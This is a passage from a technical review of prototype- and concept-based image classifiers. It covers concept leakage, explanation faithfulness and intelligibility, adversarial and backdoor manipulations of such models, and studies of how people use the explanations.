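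Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can agree with the species labels much more than 82% of the time only by using cues to the species. This is plausible but slightly too strong. Only one person labelled each photograph, and some of the disagreements with the species labels are that person's mistakes, which a model that examined the right part could avoid. Keeping only the labels the annotators were certain about raised the agreement to just 84%, but annotators can make mistakes even when they are certain.

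The PGCM almost certainly learned from species labels, because it reached a balanced accuracy of 90%. Models in the audit that trained on labels for individual photographs reached a plain accuracy of only about 80% on those labels, and plain accuracy is usually easier to raise than balanced accuracy.

In the audit's next test, Saralajew and colleagues measured how well a species can be identified from the concepts alone. They trained classifiers on the annotators' 112 yes-or-no labels for each photograph, without the photograph itself. The best classifier identified the right species 37.5% of the time. The PGCM's final step also receives only 112 yes-or-no values, but it reached 63.4%. Its predicted concepts therefore contain considerably more information about the species than the annotators' labels do.

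Some of that information could be legitimate, because the encoder may detect a bird's colours more reliably than a hurried annotator. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37% as a rough reference point, not a ceiling. Rounding the concepts doesn't remove the extra information, because each species has a unique row of labels and a complete, correct row identifies the species.

To find out where such information comes from, they varied how much of the image a concept predictor could use. They used a BagNet, a network in which each output depends on one small square of the image. A square of 33 × 33 pixels covers about 2% of their 224 × 224 pixel images. They then tested whether a simple classifier could predict the species from the concept scores.

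| What each output can see | Concept accuracy (%) | Species accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most or all of the image (ResNet-50) | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2 | 15.9 |

With squares 33 pixels wide, the concept scores carried about as much information about the species as the annotators' labels. The ResNet-50 scores carried much more, so most of the extra information came from outside a small region. The networks differ in other ways too, and very small squares can miss a whole bill or wing pattern, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of species cues exactly.

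Restricting the view did not ensure that the model used the relevant part of the image. Saralajew and colleagues located the square that produced each concept's highest score and checked whether it was near the part the concept described. When they trained the model on species labels, the square was near the right part for 80% of the head and bill concepts they checked, but only 21% of the wing concepts and 1% of the tail concepts. The head is often the best clue to a species, and the model used it to predict the colours of other parts. When they trained the model on labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% for head and bill concepts, 39% for wing concepts and 8% for tail concepts.

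They also ran the blurring test on a concept embedding model, which uses the whole image and represents each concept by a vector as well as a score. Blurring the relevant part of a photograph lowered the concept scores by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.017 more than blurring a random region. The predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. These results agree with the earlier masking experiments by Raman and colleagues.

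These results make it likely that the PGCM infers many bird concepts at least partly from the species. Its alignment table can't rule this out, because a prototype labelled "black wing" may show a bird with black wings even if the model selects it because of the head. A direct test would blur the wings in new photographs and check whether the weight moves to other prototypes. The face and digit models are less vulnerable because they mask everything outside the relevant region, but they can still use one concept as a proxy for another within the same region, as with "heavy makeup" and "no beard" on the skin.

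The audit also compared a single shared embedding with a separate embedding for each concept. Its models score a concept by the highest cosine similarity between a learned concept vector and the embeddings at different positions in the image. The ResNet-50 version reached 95.8% concept accuracy with separate embeddings and 82.5% with a shared one. A shared embedding can be close to the vectors for "black wing" and "striped wing" only if those vectors are close to each other. The PGCM instead avoids this difficulty by allowing one prototype to have both labels.

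In a separate experiment, Saralajew and colleagues scaled both the embeddings and the concept weights of a standard concept bottleneck model to length 1. Concept accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 81.6%, but species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%. They conclude that the embeddings' length carried information about the species. The lack of a sharpness factor may also have contributed to this drop, since a sigmoid applied to a plain cosine can only produce scores between 0.27 and 0.73.

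### Concept-based Similarity Reasoning

*Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning* (Huy, Tran and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for medical images that replaces the average with a maximum. This is closer to the idea that a concept is present if something in the image looks like one of its examples. The model is based on how radiologists consult an atlas of typical findings. Its concepts are findings such as "lung fluid" or "enlarged heart", and its final answer is a disease.

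Each concept has its own prototypes, 100 in the main experiments. The encoder produces an embedding f(h, w) for each position in the image, and a further network P, the projector, adjusts it for the comparison. The cosine between the result and a prototype p forms a similarity map:

S(h, w) = cos(p, P(f(h, w)))

Each prototype's score is the highest value in its map. A linear layer or another simple classifier predicts the disease from all the prototypes' scores. The model doesn't use a softmax to divide weight among the prototypes at prediction time, so an unfamiliar image can get low scores on all of them, and many similar negative examples can't outweigh one good match.

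To create the prototypes, Huy and colleagues first train a network to predict which findings are present. The network produces an activation map for each finding. They use this map to average the embeddings in the relevant region of each training image, which gives a vector for that finding in that image. These vectors were too specific. One made from an image with a pacemaker, for example, failed to highlight pacemakers in other images.

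They therefore train the projector and the prototypes together so that each vector moves towards its own finding's prototypes and away from those of other findings. The similarity of a vector v to finding k is

sim_k(v) = Σ_m q_m cos(p_km, v)

where p_km is prototype m of the finding and the weights q_m come from a softmax over the same cosines, multiplied by a sharpness factor. The closest prototype gets most of the weight, so different forms of a finding can have different prototypes. Finally, they replace each prototype with the nearest vector from a real training image, which the model can display with the relevant region highlighted.

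Huy and colleagues tested the model on two sets of chest x-rays, TBX11K (for tuberculosis) and VinDr-CXR, and on ISIC, a set of skin images. The table gives the F1 score in per cent, averaged over the diseases so that rare ones count as much as common ones. For ProtoPNet on TBX11K, it shows the best of three versions, the one with 3,000 prototypes.

| Model | TBX11K | VinDr-CXR | ISIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
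| Concept bottleneck, trained jointly | 88.6 | 50.1 | 45.5 |
| ProtoPNet | 94.1 | 41.4 | 38.5 |
| PIP-Net | 94.0 | 45.1 | 69.9 |
| Concept-based Similarity Reasoning | 94.4 | 54.6 | 71.5 |

The model did best on all three datasets, but its lead over ProtoPNet on TBX11K is only 0.3 points, which could be chance. Its 4.5-point lead on VinDr-CXR is more convincing, although an F1 score of 54.6% is low for a diagnostic tool. These scores measure only the diagnosis, not whether the model identified the findings correctly.

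Checking which part of the image the model responds to comes closer to measuring alignment. For x-rays of tuberculosis, Huy and colleagues took the prototype that contributed most to the diagnosis and checked whether the highest point in its similarity map fell inside the area that annotators had marked. It did in 60.9% of cases, compared with 55.1% for the concept bottleneck model's activation maps, 19.5% for PIP-Net and 8.8% for ProtoPNet.

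The figure rose from 60.9% to 79.5% after doctors reviewed the prototypes and discarded unsuitable ones. They removed only 14 of the 1,400 prototypes, so 1% of the set had caused many of the misplaced matches. The F1 score fell slightly, from 94.4% to 94.0%. Huy and colleagues suggest that the original model may have scored higher because it relied on shortcuts, such as image features that happen to accompany the disease. The review therefore seems to have made the model more trustworthy, despite the lower F1 score.

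A doctor can also correct the model while it is examining an image by drawing a positive box around an important area or a negative box around an area to ignore. The model sets all negative cosines to 0, then multiplies each similarity map by 1 inside positive boxes, by 0 inside negative boxes and by a neutral weight, 0.2 in the experiments, everywhere else. Suppose a prototype for "lung fluid" has a cosine of 0.9 with an irrelevant shadow outside the boxes and 0.6 with an area inside a positive box. The shadow's value falls to 0.18, so the prototype's score becomes 0.6, the value from the area the doctor marked.

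If a doctor draws only a negative box, the same formula also reduces similarity in the rest of the image to a fifth of its original value. This lowers the scores of correct matches as well, and the final classifier may not have been trained on scores this low.

Alternatively, the doctor can reject a concept, which sets the scores of all its prototypes to 0. To avoid overloading the doctor, the model displays only the most similar prototype for each concept, so a chest x-ray has 14 comparisons.

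In the published test of these corrections, the users were a medical student and someone without medical training. Huy and colleagues asked for their help only when the probabilities of the two most likely diagnoses differed by less than 0.3. The table gives the results on TBX11K. For comparison, its second row gives the results obtained with the dataset's own boxes around the signs of tuberculosis.

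| Correction | F1 (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 94.4 |
| Boxes from the dataset | 94.9 |
| Boxes from the non-expert | 94.5 |
| Boxes from the medical student | 94.7 |
| Concepts rejected by the medical student | 95.1 |
| Both kinds of correction by the medical student | 94.9 |

The gains are small, partly because the model was already accurate and received human help only in doubtful cases. Rejecting concepts helped most, but adding boxes to those rejections lowered the score slightly. Because only one person of each kind took part, the differences may reflect the individuals as much as the methods.

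## Whether the displayed examples explain the decision to a person

A model may display an apple to explain why it labelled an orange "round". This explanation is unfaithful if the apple had little effect on the score. It can also be faithful but unintelligible, if the apple determined the score because of its colour or the lighting rather than its shape and a person comparing the two pictures can't tell.

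The concept formula makes the displayed examples a largely faithful explanation, because each prototype contributes exactly its weight times its label to the score. In the worked example at β = 10, the apple contributes 0.73 of the orange's score of 0.999 for "round", and the ball contributes 0.27. An interface that displayed only the apple would omit the ball's contribution, so it should also report the displayed examples' share of the total weight.

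A large contribution doesn't mean that the score depended on that prototype. If a developer removes the apple at β = 10, the softmax redistributes its weight to the other prototypes, and the score for "round" only falls to 0.997. At β = 1, the apple contributes just 0.35, but removing it lowers the score from 0.67 to 0.49, and the model no longer classifies the orange as round. To find out whether a prototype was necessary, a person has to remove it and recalculate the score.

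It is harder to establish whether a person can understand the explanation, because that depends on what made the two embeddings similar and on whether the person would notice it in the pictures.

### When the model and a person disagree about similarity

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argued that explanation by comparison needs image patches with a high similarity score to look alike to a person, and patches that look alike to a person to have a high score. They tested both requirements on ProtoPNet, the bird classifier with learned part prototypes, using three different encoders.

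Researchers tested whether a high similarity score implies a visible resemblance. They took a correctly classified photograph and one of its closest prototypes, such as a bird's head that the model had matched to the head in the photograph. They then searched for small pixel changes that would lower the similarity at the head and raise it somewhere else, such as the stomach. No pixel value could change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to notice. In one published example, the altered stomach scored as more similar to the head prototype than the real head had, and the model still predicted the right species.

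The search succeeded for 99.5% of 200 correctly classified photographs with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. A search counted as successful if at least one of the photograph's five closest prototypes moved to the chosen place, so the rate for any single prototype would be lower. The noise also has to be designed for a particular model. The experiment shows that a high similarity score doesn't guarantee a visible resemblance, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary photographs mislead people.

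In their second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues used JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller by discarding fine detail and leaves faint artefacts. They compressed all the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen bird species and left those of the other 100 species unchanged. They then compared the model's response to compressed and uncompressed versions of the same test photographs. This experiment is closer to ordinary use, because a similar pattern could arise by accident if a developer collected different classes from different sources.

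The two versions looked almost identical to a person. But in the published examples, the similarity to the closest prototype dropped sharply without the compression, and other prototypes often ranked first instead. The table gives the models' accuracy in per cent.

| Encoder | Test images compressed as in training | No test images compressed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 44.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 46.1 |
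| VGG-19 | 81.1 | 49.6 |

Only about half of the test images differ between the two columns. Accuracy on that half must therefore have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points, which shows that the models relied heavily on the artefacts.

The explanations in this experiment were faithful, since the displayed prototypes produced the scores. But a viewer who saw two similar wings would naturally conclude that the model had matched the wings, and nothing in the display would suggest compression. Concept labels would not solve this problem, because every label could be right while the model matched something else, as with the white backgrounds described earlier.

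Hoffmann and colleagues also tried two countermeasures. One was training on images with noise designed to mislead the model, which reduced the success rate of the first experiment to 34.0% for ResNet-18 and 27.0% for ResNet-34. But accuracy on normal photographs also fell, from 75.8% to 56.3% for ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% for ResNet-34.

To address the compression problem, the researchers gave every training image a 50% chance of being compressed, regardless of species. The similarities became much steadier, though not completely stable. The researchers say their countermeasures reduce accuracy, but this one changed it little. On uncompressed photographs, the models were between 1.9 points less accurate and 0.6 points more accurate than their ordinary ProtoPNets. However, a developer has to anticipate the disturbance and include it in training.

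### Bird classifiers with car prototypes

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, changed the prototypes instead of the input. They used ProtoViT, a transformer-based relative of ProtoPNet that compares image patches by cosine similarity. After training it to recognise birds, they replaced its prototypes with the most similar parts of car photographs and briefly retrained the model. For comparison, they did the same with photographs of bird species outside the original dataset. The figures are percentage accuracies on the usual bird photographs, averaged over five runs.

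| Encoder | Original bird prototypes | Other bird species | Cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |

With the two better encoders, replacing every prototype with part of a car reduced accuracy by only 1.5 to 2.5 points. In one explanation, the most important evidence that a bird was a least auklet, a kind of seabird, was the similarity between its eye and a car headlight. That match scored 3.23 out of a possible 4, where the score is the sum of the cosine similarities for four pairs of patches.

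One likely reason is that prototypes can serve as reference points for locating an embedding. The cosines between a scaled embedding and d independent vectors determine all d of its numbers, whatever pictures the vectors came from. With 2,000 prototypes, the final layer has plenty of information about the input and can learn which combinations of similarities indicate each species. In that case, high accuracy is not evidence that individual prototypes show anything relevant to the decision.

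The calculation used the car parts, so these explanations were faithful in the same sense as those in the compression experiment. Baniecki and Biecek are more concerned about confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that fits what one already believes. Some matches, such as a black wing with a black car door, seem reasonable once a person looks for a reason. They warn that people also look for reasons to accept matches with ordinary bird prototypes, where there is no obvious mismatch, such as a headlight, to make them suspicious.

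They consider concept bottleneck models more resistant to this manipulation because those models use labelled concepts instead of replaceable prototypes, but they did not test any. This argument applies only partly to a prototype-based concept model, which has labelled concepts but also stores examples that someone could replace. Its labels make the substitution easier to spot, because a car door labelled "black wing" is plainly wrong, whereas ProtoViT displays the same door without naming the feature it supposedly shares with the bird.

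The displayed examples can also fail to show what caused a decision. Baniecki and Biecek tampered with the training of PIP-Net models for skin images and bone x-rays so that a small mark in the corner of an image would change the diagnosis. In one version, they also trained the models to keep the explanation nearly the same when the mark was present. The mark changed between 75% and 91% of diagnoses, depending on the encoder and dataset, and the highlighted regions often didn't include it. Inspecting all the prototypes might not reveal the tampering either, because none of the images used to display them contained the mark.

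This attack requires access to the training process, so it isn't evidence about honestly trained models. It does show that a decision can have a hidden cause even when the prototypes look plausible. The medical models also failed to reproduce PIP-Net's reported success at rejecting unfamiliar images. They accepted about 65% of bird photographs as familiar.

### Studies of people using the explanations

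These experiments relied on the researchers' own judgement of what looks similar to people. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested the usefulness of explanations with nearly 1,000 participants. It compared four methods: ProtoPNet; ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree; BagNet, which classifies small image patches; and GradCAM, which highlights the regions that influenced an ordinary network.

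Explanations led people to trust the model's predictions, even wrong ones. The explanations for correct and incorrect predictions were also too similar for people to tell which predictions were correct. This is a serious problem for decision support, where an explanation is most valuable when it helps someone catch a mistake. Concept labels might have helped, but the two prototype models had none.

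In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi and colleagues (2023) dispute whether the questions in *HIVE* suit prototype-based models. Participants had to rate several vague qualities on fine-grained scales, which people do inconsistently. The questions also assumed that each part of an explanation makes sense by itself. The display sorted the prototypes by class and hid their similarity scores, although many of these models use all the prototypes and their scores together to reach a decision.

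The objection that participants weren't shown the scores is fair if the aim is to test the complete explanation. But showing the scores would make it difficult to test whether the pictures explain the decision. A participant who sees weights of 0.73 and 0.27 beside two prototypes labelled "round" can add them up and predict the model's answer without looking at either picture. A test of intelligibility needs a question that participants can't answer from the numbers, such as which change to the orange would lower its similarity to the apple.

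The largest recent study, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), looked at named concepts without prototypes. It asked 363 people to classify emails as legitimate or fraudulent and 342 others to tell two species of sparrow apart. Each person classified ten items. In both tasks, a concept bottleneck model with six concepts gave advice that was right for eight of the ten items. The email concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request", and the bird concepts included "striped chest" and "white throat".

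Participants received one of four levels of support. The table gives the percentage of items they classified correctly.

| Support from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Predicted class | 81 | 79 |
| Predicted class and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| The same, with the option to change concepts | 83 | 83 |

For emails, all three kinds of support helped, but the differences between them could be due to chance. For sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people working alone, and they did not do significantly better than the group that saw only the predicted class. A person and the model together did only slightly better than the model alone, which would have been right 80% of the time.

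The comparison with people working alone is less reliable in the sparrow study. Bogani and colleagues excluded 196 participants who failed an attention check, 130 of them from the group without support. Those who remained in that group were presumably more attentive than average, which would make the benefit of support look smaller than it was.

The clearest evidence that concepts help people catch errors comes from the emails that the model classified wrongly. People who saw the concepts but couldn't change them judged 68% of these emails correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the predicted class. The corresponding differences for the sparrows were not significant.

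People who could change the concepts mostly used the option sensibly. In the sparrow task, they changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correct ones. They were right on 88% of the birds where they changed a concept and 79% of the others. But about a third of the participants never changed a concept. Excluding them raised the group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly better than with the predicted class alone.

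The people who chose to interact may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference in the email task, so motivation probably doesn't explain the whole effect. They suggest that interaction helps when the task is unfamiliar and the concepts are easy to see. It is easier to tell whether a bird has a white throat than whether an email creates time pressure. In both tasks, however, the people who changed concepts were less inclined than those who saw only the predicted class to agree that the model could outperform a novice.

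These results support using named concepts in a prototype-based model, since a person can compare "striped chest" with the bird in front of them. They don't show whether displaying a stored bird with a striped chest would help further. The example might clarify what the model counts as striped, or increase trust in a wrong answer, as in *HIVE*. An experiment could separate these effects by adding a group that sees the closest prototypes beside each concept.

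The conditions were also unusually favourable. Bogani and colleagues chose photographs in which every concept was clearly visible and checked the labels by hand. Participants could review all six concepts for each bird, which would be much harder with the 112 in the full bird dataset.

### Several pictures for each prototype

Ma and colleagues display several patches for each prototype to help a viewer work out which property the model is using. In one of their examples, a ProtoPNet prototype for the ruby-throated hummingbird shows a red throat, which a viewer would take as the reason for the match. The patches for the corresponding prototype in their own model include both red and grey throats, so that prototype apparently represents the grey head and its transition to the body more generally.

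An online survey with 50 responses tested the idea on ten bird photographs. For each photograph, participants saw explanations for the two most likely species, without their probabilities, and had to choose the one the model had predicted. People who saw several patches per prototype were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 51.5% for ProtoPNet's single patches. The lower figure is within the margin of error of the 50% expected from guessing.

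The difference between the two methods is statistically significant, but it amounts to about one more correct answer in ten, and people still got almost four in ten wrong. The test used only ten photographs, so the gain could be quite different for other images. The task measures whether people can use the evidence to reach a prediction, not whether they can name the feature behind it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that viewers still have to infer what each prototype means.

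Concept labels could reduce this remaining uncertainty. If several stored birds differ in colour, pose and background but all have the label "striped chest", a person can check that specific claim against the pictures. More pictures still can't reveal a shared property that people overlook, such as compression artefacts present in every photograph.

### Training for similarity that people recognise

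PIP-Net tries to make the encoder's idea of similarity closer to a person's. As Baniecki and Biecek describe it, training creates two altered versions of each image, for example with different colours or contrast, and rewards the model for matching corresponding patches to the same prototype. If z′ and z″ are the prototype weights for the same patch in the two versions, the alignment loss is

L = −Σ log(z′ · z″)

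where the sum covers all the patches. Suppose there are two prototypes and the weights for a patch are (0.9, 0.1) in one version. If they are (0.8, 0.2) in the other, the dot product is 0.74 and the loss is 0.30. If they are (0.1, 0.9), the dot product is 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.71. Assigning every patch to one prototype would bring this loss to zero, so a second loss penalises any prototype that goes unused in a batch of images.

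This training addresses one of the two requirements that Hoffmann and colleagues set out, that the model should treat patches as similar when they differ only in ways people would ignore. It doesn't directly teach the converse, that patches matching the same prototype should look alike to people. A prototype could respond to both beaks and twigs, and the alignment loss would stay low as long as both still matched it after the image was altered. The benefit is also limited to the kinds of alteration used in training.

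### Masking and re-encoding

Masking everything outside the relevant region, as the PGCM does for faces, mainly supports faithfulness. It also narrows down what a match could be based on, but a viewer still can't tell whether two hair regions match in colour, length or texture.

Re-encoding the displayed picture also concerns faithfulness, because it keeps a prototype from using information that the picture lacks. Neither step guarantees that a person will notice the relevant information. For example, compression artefacts would survive both steps, because they are in both the region and the picture.

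### How three current designs compare

Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, compared ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and ProtoPool, which shares its prototypes among classes. They trained all three with a ResNet-50 encoder on four image datasets and calculated 22 measures of explanation quality, including 13 they introduced. The table gives results for the bird photographs. A prototype counts as active in an image if its similarity is more than a tenth of the highest similarity in that image.

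| Model | Accuracy (%) | Prototypes in use | Active per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoPNet | 70.2 | 2,000 | 1,348 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3 | 205 | 168 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0 | 858 | 68 |

A display of the five closest prototypes omits more than 1,300 active ones in ProtoPNet and about 63 in PIP-Net. These counts overstate the difference between the models for a single prediction, because most prototypes have no weight for most species. The reported share of zero weights implies that both models connect each species to about 14 prototypes on average. But explaining why one species scored higher than the other 199 involves many more comparisons in ProtoPNet. ProtoPNet's final layer has about one negative weight for every four positive ones, so some evidence counts against a species, while PIP-Net has no negative weights.

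To test stability, Schlinge and colleagues slightly changed each image's brightness, contrast and colours, and added noise, blur and light JPEG compression. PIP-Net's similarities changed the least, as expected from its training. The researchers had trained all three models on images with altered colours and lighting, so PIP-Net's advantage probably comes from its alignment loss as well as from exposure to such images.

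One test added noise outside the highlighted regions. If a highlight covers everything that affects a prototype's similarity score, the score should stay about the same. The results were mixed but best for PIP-Net. ProtoPNet's scores appeared to depend on wider areas than the highlights showed, so a viewer who looked only at the highlighted patch would miss some of the evidence.

PIP-Net led overall, but only slightly on consistency, the measure closest to intelligibility. Schlinge and colleagues used the part locations in the bird dataset to measure whether each prototype matched the same part, such as the beak, in different photographs. Consistency was low for all three models. Prototypes that seemed to have a clear meaning in one image often matched something else in the next.

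These models were roughly 5 to 10 points less accurate than originally published, and PIP-Net used a grid of 7 × 7 patches instead of its usual 28 × 28, which makes it harder to isolate small parts. The calculated measures also can't replace tests with people, since a prototype could match the beak every time and a viewer could still be unable to tell whether the beak's shape or colour caused the match.
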